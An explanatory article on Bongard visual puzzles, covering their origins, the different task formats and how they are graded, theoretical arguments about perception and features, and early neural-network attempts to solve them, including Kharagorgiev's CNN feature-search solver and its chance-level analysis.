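# Can neural networks solve Bongard problems?

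## What is a Bongard problem, and what counts as solving one?

A Bongard problem (BP) is a visual puzzle of twelve small black-and-white images, six to the left of a dividing line and six to the right. The images on the left share a property that none on the right has, and the solver must work out what it is. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published the first hundred in 1967 as a challenge to machine vision. Researchers cite them by number, from BP#1 to BP#100.

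In *Phaeaco*, a doctoral dissertation about a program for solving Bongard problems, Foundalis (2006) calls BP#6 one of the simplest. Each image on the left shows a triangle, and each image on the right shows a quadrilateral. The shapes are either outlines or solid black, according to *BP6 Triangle vs. quadrilateral*, a page on the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems, a website where users collect such puzzles. The solver has to ignore the filling and count the sides.

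BP#75 is harder to put into words. Every image contains a triangle and an arc, so listing the shapes would not distinguish the two sides. According to the Encyclopedia's page *BP75 Triangle located at the concave side of an arc*, the triangle is inside the bend of the arc in the left-hand images, roughly like a ball in a bowl, and outside the bend in the right-hand images.

The answer to a Bongard problem is a rule that is true of every image on one side and of none on the other. Sometimes the rule for the right side is the negation of the rule for the left. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2025) gives the example of BP#24, where the left images contain a circle and the right images do not. More often the right side has a positive rule of its own, as in BP#6, where the right images are quadrilaterals.

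### The original hundred and the later collections

The puzzles first appeared in the appendix to Bongard's book *Problema uznavaniya*, which Nauka published in Moscow in 1967. In the preface, Bongard writes that he developed the ideas together with three colleagues, V. V. Maksimov, M. S. Smirnov and M. N. Vaintsvaig. Spartan Books published an English translation, *Pattern Recognition*, in 1970. Foundalis's *References for Bongard Problems and Related Topics* lists the Russian edition as the original, though recent papers often date the puzzles to 1970.

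Western readers mostly learned of the puzzles from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed them and sketched how a program might solve them. Two years earlier, Hofstadter had drawn 56 more in a manuscript he never published, and he wrote down no answers. Foundalis, who worked in Hofstadter's research group, spent over half an hour on some of them without success, and visitors to his website eventually sent in the solutions.

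That website still carries Foundalis's *Index of Bongard Problems*, which sorts the puzzles by the concepts in their solutions and credits concepts to eleven designers, including Bongard. Its numbering reaches at least 394. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems is larger. Its founders modelled it on an online catalogue of integer sequences and relaxed the puzzle format, so a page may hold any number of examples on each side, and the examples may be animations or even other Bongard problems. The numbering runs to about 1,290 in a copy on Hugging Face, a dataset-hosting site, with edits up to March 2026.

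Bongard ordered his original hundred problems with some care. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger et al., 2026) describes them as a curriculum that introduces new concepts one at a time, for people to solve in sequence. For example, the shapes on the left of BP#18 have a "neck", where they narrow sharply in the middle, and those on the right do not. Every shape in BP#19 and BP#20 has a neck. The rule in BP#19 is whether the neck is horizontal or vertical, and the rule in BP#20 is whether two dots touch the shape on the same side of the neck or on opposite sides. Someone who has just solved BP#18 already has the idea of a neck in mind for the next two, an advantage that a program lacks if it treats each problem separately.

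Bongard problems use simple drawings to represent a wide range of concepts. BP#1 contrasts empty images with non-empty ones. Other problems depend on size, symmetry, counting, the direction of a spiral, or which of two overlapping shapes is on top. The solver may also have to see the same shape differently in different problems. Linhares (2000) points out in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems* that a triangle is a single object in BP#6, but must be seen as three separate lines in BP#85 and BP#91.

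BP#100 contrasts the letter A with the Cyrillic letter Б. The Encyclopedia's page *BP100 The letter A vs. the letter Б* calls it the only one of the hundred that refers to human culture. Linhares would probably disagree. He observes that BP#52, which is about the directions of arrows, is easy for people because they learn in infancy to follow arrows, but would be very hard for an intelligence that had never seen the symbol. He adds that geometry alone should be enough to solve any valid problem, so on his view culture affects how hard a puzzle is but isn't needed to solve it.

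### Which rule is the right one?

For any twelve different images, endless rules separate the six on the left from the six on the right. The Encyclopedia gives a deliberately silly rule that always works, in which an image belongs on the left if it "is either the first left image, or the second left image", and so on through all six. Its editors therefore ask that the intended solution be by far the conceptually simplest. They say they have no precise definition of "simplest", but report that people keep arriving at the same solutions to good puzzles, including hard ones.

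In *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns* (1975), Bongard's colleague Maksimov describes an early solving program and requires it to find the same rule that people find in the same images. Langenfeld and colleagues accept any rule in words that properly separates the two sides. The two standards usually agree, but not always. For example, the usual solution to BP#50 is "vertical axis of symmetry" against "no axis of symmetry", but according to the notes in the Hugging Face copy, "no vertical axis of symmetry" fits the right-hand images equally well.

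A more serious difficulty is that a machine can separate the images without having anything a person would call a rule. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, showed this with a decision tree, a standard method that sorts examples through a chain of yes-or-no tests. They measured properties such as the position, area and perimeter of the shapes and let the method select the tests. On BP#2, which contrasts large shapes with small ones, it used perimeter, which is close to the intended rule. In BP#71, the intended rule is whether some shape lies inside a shape that itself lies inside another. The decision tree sorted those images without error, but it used small accidental differences in perimeter that have nothing to do with the rule.

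A measurement that has nothing to do with the rule can still separate the two sides by luck. If the twelve images are ranked by such a measurement, there are 924 possibilities for which six come first, and two of them separate the sides perfectly, so the chance is 1 in 462. With about 320 unrelated measurements, there is an even chance that at least one separates the sides, and a method that can chain several tests together needs far fewer measurements.

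Depeweg and colleagues also conclude that a Bongard problem is a piece of communication. Bongard chose his images deliberately, varying irrelevant features to rule out competing rules, and removing a single image can make a puzzle ambiguous. In BP#21, every left image contains a small shape, and in one of them all the shapes are small. Without that image, a solver could reasonably conclude that each left image must also contain a large shape.

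### The forms of the task

Bongard wanted solvers to state the rule. Researchers have since posed the puzzles in several other forms, mostly because the original form is hard to grade and, until recently, was too difficult for most learning systems. The last column of the table gives the score a solver would get by guessing.

| Form | What the solver receives | What the solver returns | Score from guessing |
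|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended solving | All twelve images, sorted into sides | The rule, in words | Close to zero |
| Multiple choice | The twelve images and a list of rule pairs | One pair from the list | 1% with 100 pairs, 10% with 10 |
| Classification | Images whose side is known, plus a new image | The side of the new image | 50% on a single image |
| Verification | The correct rule and the images to sort | The side of each image | 50% on a single image |

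Open-ended solving keeps everything Bongard asked for, but it doesn't test whether a solver can apply its stated rule to an image. It also needs a judge, because the same rule can be worded in many ways. Wüst and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge, while Langenfeld and colleagues used two human raters and counted an answer as correct only if both accepted it.

In a multiple-choice version, the solver picks the rule from a list instead of having to think of it. Wüst and colleagues tried this with a list of the rule pairs from all hundred problems, and then with a list of only ten. The shorter list also makes it easier to reach the answer by elimination. Maksimov objected to this kind of simplification in the 1970s, writing that "recognition training is not a multiple-choice problem". He thought much of the difficulty lay in considering possible rules in an order that reaches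 the natural one first, and a fixed list of answers makes that order irrelevant.

In the classification form, the solver sees support images labelled by side and must assign a query image to one of the two sides. Bongard-LOGO, a set of 12,000 computer-generated puzzles from 2020, uses this form. It has the advantage of automatic marking, but the solver never states a rule. A solver that relies on an accidental regularity, like the perimeters in BP#71, therefore gets full marks if that regularity also holds for the query image.

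Verification tests only whether the solver can recognise a known concept in a drawing, without having to find the rule. Wüst and colleagues supply the two concepts and ask which one fits each of the twelve images. Langenfeld and colleagues supply the rule and five labelled images from each side, then ask about the remaining pair. They do this six times so that each image is tested once. The labelled images can help a lot when the concept is vague. BP#11, for instance, contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones, and without examples it is hard to know how long a shape must be to count as elongated.

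The score also depends on whether single images or whole puzzles are graded. On average, a solver that tosses a coin for each image gets half of the images right, but gets all twelve images of a puzzle right only once in 4,096 attempts.

Results in different forms therefore cannot be compared directly, even when they come from the same model and the same hundred puzzles. In the tests by Wüst and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 25 of the 100 problems when it had to state the rule, 23 when it chose among a hundred rule pairs, and 68 when it chose among ten. Lucky guesses account for little of that jump. If the model had known 64 answers and guessed the other 36, it would have scored about 68. Most of the gain must come from the task being easier. Langenfeld and colleagues report 77.5% accuracy for GPT-4o at verification, and this figure counts images, not puzzles. If a model were right on each image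 with that probability, and its errors were independent, it would sort all twelve images of a puzzle correctly only about 5% of the time. (Real errors tend to cluster in the hard puzzles, so the true share is probably higher.)

### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the network can also give correct answers for examples it was not trained on.

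A **feature** is any property of an image that a system uses to reach its answer. The perimeters and areas in the experiment by Depeweg and colleagues were features that people had chosen in advance. A neural network forms its own features during training, usually hundreds or thousands of them, and they often don't match anything we have a word for. The calculation about lucky measurements applies to these features too.

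A **convolutional network (CNN)** is a neural network for images. It slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the picture. Each filter gives a high value wherever the image matches a certain pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle. Because the same filter covers the whole image, the network can detect a corner equally well anywhere in it. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A CNN usually outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories, which suits the classification form of a Bongard problem but can't be used to write out a rule.

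**Few-shot learning** means learning a new category from a handful of examples. A CNN trained from scratch typically needs hundreds or thousands of images per category, but a Bongard problem has only six per side. Few-shot methods compensate by using features learned earlier from other images. A simple version compares the query image's features with those of the support images on each side and picks the closer side.

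**Meta-learning** is one way to prepare a network for puzzles whose rules are new to it. The network trains on thousands of small learning tasks, each of which can be a complete puzzle with support images and a query image. Training adjusts the weights according to the error on the query. This method needs far more than a hundred puzzles, so researchers began generating them by computer.

A **vision-language model (VLM)** takes images and text and answers in text. In the common design, one network converts the image into a series of numerical codes, and a large language model processes these codes with the question and writes its reply piece by piece. Because a VLM can write sentences, researchers can give it Bongard's task in the original open-ended form. But VLMs are trained on enormous collections of text and images, largely from the web. Bongard printed the answers at the end of his appendix,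 and both Foundalis's website and the Encyclopedia publish solutions online. The answers may therefore be in a VLM's training data, a problem that researchers call contamination.

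## Why were these puzzles thought to be beyond pattern recognition?

In the 1960s, a common way to classify pictures by machine was to turn each picture into a list of numbers and look for a weighted sum of those numbers that was high for one class and low for the other. A black-and-white picture on a grid of 45 by 64 points, the size Maksimov used, becomes a list of 2,880 zeros and ones, which can be treated as a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. The weighted sum defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary through that space with one class on each side.

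Bongard argued that trying to separate the two classes in his puzzles with a flat boundary was bound to fail. Linhares reports that Bongard compared the classes to a sponge and the water in it, which are too intertwined for such a boundary to divide.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the cells of a two-by-two grid have weights *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. Two cells are black, and a picture's score is the sum of their weights. The rule is whether the black cells share an edge or touch only at a corner. If every edge-sharing picture scored above some threshold *t*, then *a* + *b* > *t* and *c* + *d* > *t*, so the four weights would add up to more than 2*t*. If every corner-touching picture scored below *t*, then *a* + *d* < *t* and *b* + *c* < *t*, so the same four weights would add up to less than 2*t*. These can't both be true, and swapping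 the two classes leads to a similar contradiction. No weights can separate the classes, although a person sees the rule immediately.

The perceptron, a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, adds a stage. It applies many small tests to the picture, then takes a weighted sum of the results. Training changes only the weights. With one test for each pair of cells ("are *a* and *b* both black?"), a perceptron can easily learn the rule in the example. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert noted in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) that a perceptron finds suitable weights whenever they exist. Whether they exist depends on the tests, and Bongard thought the perceptron was inadequate for his puzzles too.

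### Bongard's view of features

Bongard thought that learning to separate classes was mainly a matter of finding the right features. In a passage from his book quoted in *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning* (Kharagorgiev, 2018), he writes that the purpose of learning lies mainly in "finding a feature space in which such separation is possible", and that once a program has a good set of features, "there is practically no question of finding a classifying rule".

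BP#6, for example, separates triangles from quadrilaterals. If each image is described only by its number of corners, any threshold between 3 and 4 solves the problem, and nearly all the difficulty lies in counting the corners. The number of corners doesn't help with BP#2, where the rule is about size, so a general solver needs either a very large stock of features or a way to make new ones.

Later authors disagree about what Bongard expected of neural networks. Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, in *Evaluation of Deep Learning on an Abstract Image Classification Dataset* (2017), write that according to Bongard, networks would never solve the puzzles. They add that by solving he meant stating the rule in words, not just classifying images, but they give no quotation or page number. Kharagorgiev, who trained a CNN on a million computer-generated drawings of shapes and then reused its features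 on the puzzles, thinks Bongard practically predicted an approach like this.

The quoted passages fit Kharagorgiev's reading better. The machines Bongard criticised did not learn their features. A modern CNN does, and its last layer is usually just a weighted sum, which defines a hyperplane in the learned feature space. Bongard was also not sceptical of learning machines in general. Foundalis's short biography, *Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard*, mentions two learning programs, "Arithmetic" and "Geometry", that Bongard and his colleagues wrote between 1959 and 1961. Maksimov adds that Bongard's book outlined a system that the group believed could overcome the difficulties of searching for a rule. Still, Bongard's remarks about feature spaces leave open how a machine could find the right features for a new puzzle from six images per side.

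### Many rules fit the same twelve images

The sponge comparison is about whole classes, such as all possible triangles and all possible quadrilaterals. Twelve particular drawings are much easier to separate. With 2,880 weights to adjust and only twelve conditions to meet, a suitable hyperplane exists for practically any twelve drawings, even if they are shuffled between the two sides at random. But that hyperplane is no guide to which side a thirteenth drawing belongs on.

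The same difficulty affects every method, not just hyperplanes. If a rule can be any way of assigning each possible picture to the left or the right, the twelve images settle only twelve of these assignments. For any new picture, exactly half of the rules that fit the twelve images put it on the left and half put it on the right, so logic alone gives the solver no reason to choose either side. The solver has to prefer some rules to others before it sees the puzzle, and its preferences have to be close to the designer's.

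This is as true of people as it is of neural networks. People manage because their preferences are usually close to the designer's. Maksimov tried to give his program similar ones, through a vocabulary like the one people use and a human-like order of search. (Another approach is to give each possible rule a probability, with simpler rules starting out ahead.)

Human preferences also depend on experience. Linhares's example is BP#64, whose images contain ovals, crosses and small circles. The two sides differ in whether the oval points towards a cross or a circle. Most people find this rule hard because they have no particular reason to follow the direction of an oval. Linhares imagines a sonar operator who is used to seeing ovals as submarines, crosses as mines and small circles as whales. The operator would notice at once that the submarines are heading for the mines on one side and the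 whales on the other.

If people can acquire useful preferences in this way, a network might acquire them through training. Maksimov accepted that prior training would help to some extent, but thought that a vocabulary of shape fragments fixed in advance would suit only a few puzzles, since patterns vary far more across the whole collection than within one puzzle. He also pointed out that words like "big" and "inside" change their meaning from puzzle to puzzle, and sometimes between pictures in the same puzzle. These doubts are strongest when the training puzzles are few and alike.

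### Hofstadter's sketch of a solver

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter sketched how a program might search for the intended rule. Hodges (2026), in *Bongard Problems*, compares the parts of that sketch with modern methods.

The program starts with preprocessing. It detects simple features from a small vocabulary, such as "line segment", "curve" and "horizontal", and uses them to identify items such as circles, right angles and vertices. It then looks for higher-level descriptions, for instance that one shape is to the right of another or that several are evenly spaced. After that it compares the descriptions of different images and describes what they have in common, producing what Hofstadter called descriptions of descriptions.

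BP#155, one of Hofstadter's own puzzles, shows why the program must compare images. The curves are longer than the straight lines in the left-hand images and shorter in the right-hand ones. A description of one image might give the lengths of its curves and lines along with many other facts, but only a comparison with other images reveals that relative length is what matters.

Most true descriptions of an image don't help to find the rule, so the program also has to focus on certain parts of the image and filter for certain kinds of property. In BP#155, for example, a filter for length would remove any description of position. Hofstadter added "sameness-detectors", which react when the descriptions of several images begin to match.

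The program also has a network of linked concepts, which lets it replace a description that almost works with a related one. The left-hand shapes in BP#10 are roughly triangular, but some have zigzag edges. If the program requires straight sides, it won't recognize these as triangles unless it can replace "zigzag" with "line segment". A hypothesis about the whole puzzle can therefore change the description of a single image, even after preprocessing has finished.

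Linhares traces the design of Hofstadter's solver to HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding program that worked upwards from the sound wave and downwards from its guesses about what was said. Hofstadter never built the solver, which Linhares attributes to the technology of the time and the size of the task.

The sketch proposes one kind of solver, so it can't show that other kinds must fail. Hodges likens preprocessing to the features that a CNN learns, and the concept network to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. The slipping is harder to match because an ordinary CNN calculates its layers in one direction, so a later layer can't change what an earlier one has already computed for that image. Other networks can feed later results back into earlier stages.

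### Can perception be separated from reasoning?

Hofstadter later made a more general argument with Chalmers and French in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992). They define high-level perception as making sense of complex data at a conceptual level, and object that traditional AI programs skipped this step because programmers wrote the descriptions by hand. One of their examples is BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws from data. If a programmer has already decided which facts are relevant, much of the work of discovery is done before the program runs.

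Chalmers and colleagues argue that perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, because the right description of a situation depends on what the thinker is trying to do with it. They therefore also reject the idea that someone could build a separate module later to supply the descriptions. Such a module would finish its work before the rest of the thinking began, so it would have no way to select the right description.

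Other analogy researchers disagree and find it useful to divide the process into stages, such as retrieving descriptions, aligning them and extracting what they share. Hofstadter's group also did some hand-coding of its own. Burns (1995), reviewing the group's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, mentions the possible criticism that the designer has to write the programs' "codelets" in advance. Codelets are the small procedures that do the programs' work.

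The complaint about hand-written descriptions does not apply to a neural network that starts from pixels, but the claim about modules might, because many networks convert each image into numbers before comparing it with anything else.

### An image with no single correct description

Linhares applied the argument to Bongard problems and made it more precise. Suppose a module describes each image without access to the other images in the puzzle. It must then give the same image the same description in every puzzle. But a drawing can need different descriptions in different puzzles, so Linhares concludes that no separate module of this kind could solve Bongard problems in all their richness.

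He gives many examples besides the triangle that becomes three lines. In BP#85, a straight line that crosses another still counts as one line, while in BP#87 the crossing divides it into separate pieces. BP#96 contrasts triangles with quadrangles, but its images contain no true triangles, only sets of lines that suggest them. BP#97 has a triangle made of circles and a circle made of triangles. An image of a single circle appears in fourteen of Bongard's puzzles, and the relevant property may be that the circle is closed, convex or large, depending on the puzzle.

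Linhares therefore replaces P(X) with a description that also depends on the scene around X. In *BONGARD-LOGO*, Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020) write this as P(X,C), where C is the context. They show a shape that belongs to "four straight lines" in one puzzle and to "six straight lines" in another. The count depends on whether lines are taken to continue through a crossing. If two of four lines cross, for example, cutting both at the crossing leaves six segments. Both counts are correct, and only the other images show which one the puzzle needs. Nie and colleagues observe that most recognition models work without context. An image classifier, for example, labels a picture of a cat without looking at any other picture.

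The argument has a gap, though, because P(X) can be a single description and still contain both counts. The solver could then describe every image separately and use the context only to decide which count matters. Linhares considers a simple version of this, where the description of a triangle also records its "threeness". He grants that this might solve BP#85 and BP#91, but replies that a triangular figure can also be divided into two objects, or some other number, and that nobody could list the relevant divisions in advance.

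That reply is convincing against a short list of symbols. Linhares's main target was RF4, a search program from the 1990s whose users entered the shapes as ready-made polygons and ovals. The reply is weaker against a neural network, whose code for an image may contain thousands of numbers, and it fails completely if the code is detailed enough to redraw the image. In that case, the solver can encode the images separately and still work out the relevant description when it compares them. Linhares recommends giving solvers the raw image.

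He also argues that no finite set of categories could cover the shapes in these puzzles. Someone who had not yet solved BP#19 or BP#20 would struggle to describe their irregular blobs over the telephone. This is a serious problem for a program that must name every shape. A neural network doesn't need names, because it can represent shapes that have no name with different combinations of numbers. But it may not have learned the distinctions that a new puzzle requires during training.

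A solver that classifies each image without context cannot solve BP#L2, a puzzle in Linhares's paper. The puzzle contrasts one line segment with two, and the same image appears on both sides. A solver that looks at that image alone must give both copies the same answer. However, Linhares admits that BP#L2 stretches the definition of a Bongard problem, and Bongard never put the same image on both sides of a puzzle.

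The arguments are strongest against a network that encodes each image separately, discards much of the detail and compares the codes in a simple way. Kharagorgiev's solver is close to this. It reduces each image to 1,050 yes-or-no features and looks for a single feature that separates the two sides. It uses context to choose the feature, so the same circle can count as convex in one puzzle and as large in another. But if none of the 1,050 features captures the difference between a line that continues through a crossing and one that stops there, the comparison can't recover it.

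None of this rules out a network that receives all twelve images together, because its description of each image can depend on the other eleven. In principle, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, including one of the form P(X,C). Training may still fail to find the right weights, especially with only a hundred puzzles to learn from.

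## How did the first neural networks do?

A hundred puzzles are far too few to train a CNN on, so the first experiments tested whether a CNN could learn the kind of concept found in Bongard problems if it had plenty of examples of that concept. In *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*, Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016) trained GoogLeNet, a CNN that had won several categories of an image-recognition contest in 2014, to recognize "horizontal" and "vertical" in computer-generated drawings. They then tested it on kinds of drawing that were not in the training set.

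After training on about 100 filled rectangles of each orientation, the network sorted filled ellipses almost perfectly. With only ten of each, it was still right about 90% of the time. But when it trained on the outlines of rectangles, it did much worse on filled rectangles, and more training images did not make the results steadier. A solver also has to ignore the difference between outlined and filled shapes in BP#6. Training on the outlines of highly varied random shapes worked better, and the network could handle filled shapes too.

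The hardest test used random shapes with a texture that ran at right angles to the shape itself. The researchers trained the network ten times, on different sets of random outlines. With larger training sets, some runs scored perfectly and others did no better than guessing, and the error during training did not predict which runs would succeed. The networks all fitted their training outlines closely but had evidently learned different rules.

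### Comparing two shapes

Many Bongard problems depend on a relation between shapes rather than on a property of a single shape, such as whether it is horizontal. In *25 years of CNNs* (2016), Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater tested neural networks on relations, using 23 problems that François Fleuret and colleagues had published in 2011. As in a Bongard problem, each has two classes of images that differ by a rule, but a program can generate as many images as a network needs. In problem 1, for example, each image contains two random outlines, which are identical in one class and different in the other.

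Stabinger and colleagues used 20 of the 23 problems. For each one, they trained GoogLeNet and LeNet, a much smaller CNN from 1989, on 20,000 images per class and tested them on another 10,000 per class. Eight of the problems depend on the position, size or grouping of the shapes. GoogLeNet was right almost every time on these, and LeNet averaged 95%. The other twelve seem to require comparing shapes, and on nine of them GoogLeNet scored 50% or 51%, no better than guessing. The researchers estimate human accuracy at 97% for the first group and 90% for the second, assuming that people who found the rule were always right and people who didn't were right half the time.

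GoogLeNet did well on three of the comparison problems, but the researchers suspected that it was not comparing shapes there either. It scored 95% on problem 17, in which each image has four shapes, three of them identical, and the rule is whether those three are all the same distance apart. The researchers then made new versions of the three problems in which all the shapes in an image were identical, and retrained the networks. GoogLeNet still scored 93% on problem 17, and its scores on the other two problems hardly changed.

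Stabinger and colleagues thought the new versions should be unsolvable, and concluded that the networks were using some accidental pattern left by the image generator. That conclusion may be too strong for problem 17, because a network could detect any three shapes at equal distances. Either way, the network's success didn't depend on telling the shapes apart. LeNet's 98% on problem 16, which is about mirror images, more clearly came from an accidental pattern, because the score fell to 50% when the researchers doubled the width and height of the images.

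The networks also needed far more examples than people did. People usually found a rule within 20 images, and often within two. GoogLeNet typically needed about 4,000 to reach 99% on the problems it could solve, and two of them took 40,000. (The comparison is a little unfair, since people come to the task with a lifetime of looking at shapes.)

In 2017, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez switched to computer-rendered chessboards, with red pawns on random squares, to avoid accidental clues. In the identity task, the network had to decide whether two boards had the same arrangement of pawns. In the symmetry task, it had to decide whether the pawns on a single board were symmetric. Each version of a task had 20,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The table gives the results for the identity task when the boards differed by only one pawn.

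| What varied between images | AlexNet | VGG16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pawns | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| The camera also shifted | 90% | 98% | 96% |
| Each board had a random position | 54% | 69% | 86% |
| The camera moved around the boards | 51% | 54% | 50% |

Each score is the best of up to 120 tests during training, so random guessing would be expected to score about 54%. In the first row, a given square is always at the same place in the image, so a network can learn which pairs of pixels have to match without learning a general concept of sameness. Random board positions make this much harder, and all three networks failed when the camera moved. Even with ten misplaced pawns, the best score with a moving camera was 64%.

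Even to get the good results, the researchers trained each network on the easy versions first and carried its weights over to the harder ones. Without this, GoogLeNet stayed at chance when the boards had random positions. Symmetry was somewhat easier. VGG16 reached 85% with a moving camera when ten pawns broke the symmetry. Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez suspect that people do such tasks by switching their attention between small areas of the boards, which none of these networks could do.

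### Kharagorgiev's solver

In 2018, Kharagorgiev tried the original puzzles in the classification form. Each of the million drawings in the CNN's training set shows one geometric shape at a random position, size and angle. Closed shapes are sometimes filled in. The CNN has nine convolutional layers and learns to name the type of shape, which it did correctly for 84.8% of new drawings. (Kharagorgiev describes 24 types, although the network has 26 outputs.)

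To solve a puzzle, the program first runs all twelve images through the CNN. Each filter produces a feature map, which is the grid of its values across the image. The program keeps the maps from the last five convolutional layers, which have 128, 128, 256, 512 and 26 filters, or 1,050 in total. It rescales the values, then reduces each map to a yes if any value is above 0.3 and a no otherwise.

Each yes-or-no feature records whether a pattern occurs anywhere in the image. This helps when the rule is about a type of shape, because the shape's position doesn't matter. But the feature doesn't record where the pattern is or how often it occurs. A filter could respond to an arrangement of several shapes, but the layer sizes limit how much of the image it can cover. Even in the last layer, each number depends on a patch at most 54 pixels wide, in an image 104 pixels wide. The training drawings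 also contain only one shape each, so learning relations between shapes would not have helped the CNN.

The program then has ten support images, five from each side, and two query images, one from each side. It searches for a feature that has one value for all five support images on the left and the opposite value for all five on the right. The feature must also have different values for the two query images, since they come from different sides. The program uses the first feature that meets both conditions to assign each query image to a side. If there is no such feature, it gives no answer.

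In BP#6, six of the 1,050 features separated the support images. Five of them had the same value for both query images, so the program rejected them. The sixth, feature 731, sorted the query images correctly. If the numbering follows the order of the layers, this feature comes from the second-to-last convolutional layer, and none of the 26 outputs for naming shapes separated the triangles from the quadrilaterals. In BP#62, two features separated the support images and had different values for the two query images, but both put the query images on the wrong sides.

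Kharagorgiev ran the program on 232 puzzles from Foundalis's collection. It answered 47 of them and got 41 right.

| Designer | Puzzles | Answered | Correct, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard | 1–100 | 20% | 89% |
| Hofstadter | 101–156 | 10% | 100% |
| Foundalis | 157–200 | 25% | 73% |
| Insana | 201–232 | 10% | 100% |

These percentages work out to about 40 answers, but the totals show 47. The totals would fit if the program had answered 27 or 28 of Bongard's puzzles, so the 20% in the first row is probably a mistake.

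### How many of the answers were luck?

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the rule and is equally likely to be yes or no for any image. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being yes for all five support images on the left and no for all five on the right, and the same chance of the reverse, so it has a 2 in 1,024 chance of separating the two sides. With 1,050 features like this, about two per puzzle would separate the support images by luck.

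This is why the program also needs the query images. A feature that follows the rule always has different values for the two query images, but an irrelevant one does so only half the time. Checking for this difference therefore removes about half of the features that fit by chance and none of those that follow the rule. The check requires two query images from different sides, so it wouldn't work in a test with only one.

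On these assumptions, about one lucky feature per puzzle would still pass the check, and the program would answer well over half of the puzzles by luck, but it answered only 20%. The real features must separate the support images by luck less often than assumed, probably because many of them are yes for almost every image or for almost none. For example, if a feature is yes for only one image in five, the chance that it separates the support images by luck falls to about 1 in 4,800.

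A feature that passes the check by luck is as likely to put the query images the wrong way round as the right way, so luck alone would get about 23.5 of the 47 answers right. The chance of getting 41 or more this way is less than one in ten million, so some of the features clearly contain information about the rules. But luck probably still played a part. If all six wrong answers came from lucky features, about six of the right answers probably did too, which leaves roughly 35 puzzles in which the program found something connected to the rule.

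This is an achievement for a CNN that had never trained on a Bongard problem, but 35 problems are only 15% of the collection. Comparing its 87% correct with later systems' scores is misleading, because those systems usually have to answer every puzzle. If the program had tossed a coin for the 185 puzzles it left unanswered, it would have got about 134 of the 232 right, or 58%.

The program also never outputs a rule. Feature 731 may respond to the number of corners, or to a certain angle that is common in quadrilaterals and rare in triangles, and the score would be the same. Kharagorgiev recognised this weakness, which Phaeaco, Foundalis's hand-built solver, does not have. One suggested remedy was to highlight the pixels that decided the answer. Another was to have a network draw new images for each side, on the view that a network able to do this would have understood the concept.

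### Other attempts on the original puzzles

Xinyu Yun, Tanner Bohn and Charles Ling took a similar approach in *A Deeper Look at Bongard Problems* (2020). Song and Yuan (2024) write in *Solving the Clustering Reasoning Problems by Modeling a Deep-Learning-Based Probabilistic Model* that the network first trained on images with visual features like those in the puzzles, and a separate classifier then used what the network had learned to sort the puzzle images. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* that this work also tested only few-shot classification and didn't try to describe the rules.

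In *Towards a Solution to Bongard Problems* (2022), Youssef, Zečević and colleagues divided each of the original hundred puzzles into pairs of images. A program looked at one pair at a time and decided whether the two images came from the same side. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. It gained 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 point for a wrong one. It could also skip, which scored 0 and replaced one of the two images.

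Youssef and colleagues report that the program learned good features for about 27 of the hundred puzzles. They gave it pairs of images because people often solve Bongard problems by comparing two images at a time. Each puzzle has 144 ordered pairs if an image can also be paired with itself, and in half of them both images come from the same side. People can remember the rest of the puzzle while they compare two images, but the program received only the current pair. A large triangle and a small triangle belong together if the rule is about shape, but not if it is about size. Without the other images, the program has to rely on general similarity or recognise which puzzle the pair comes from. The 27 puzzles are therefore weak evidence that it can find a new rule. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that the task is only a stand-in for Bongard's.

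### What changed for same and different

In 2016, Stabinger and colleagues concluded that CNNs have "an inherent problem" with comparing shapes. Other researchers' later results on the problems by Fleuret and colleagues, which Stabinger and colleagues collected in their review, made this look less certain. In 2019, Messina and colleagues got 95% or more on four of the comparison problems, including problem 1, but needed 400,000 training images. GoogLeNet had done no better than guessing on any of the four. A year later, Funke and colleagues got above 90% on all 23 problems with 28,000 images. They used ResNet-50, a CNN with shortcuts that let information skip layers, and had first trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

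The number of training images still mattered a great deal. On problem 20, which also requires comparing shapes, ResNet-50 got 93% with 28,000 training images but only 56% with 1,000. Before they co-wrote *A Deeper Look at Bongard Problems*, Bohn and Ling had worked with Hu on a method that used only 20 images. They gave the network a Fourier transform of each image, which describes the image as a sum of waves and makes repeated shapes easier to detect. The network solved problem 1 perfectly, but the transform did most of the comparing before the network received the image. The method averaged only 70% over all the problems.

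Stabinger and colleagues doubted that even the best of these networks had learned what "same" means. The image generator makes identical shapes by copying one and different shapes by generating a new one at random, so two different shapes rarely look alike. A network might therefore do well by checking for a few rough similarities, such as three sharp corners in each shape. A ResNet-50's mistakes on problem 1 fit this explanation, because the different shapes it called identical often shared such features. ResNets also did poorly when the researchers tested them on a more tightly controlled task.

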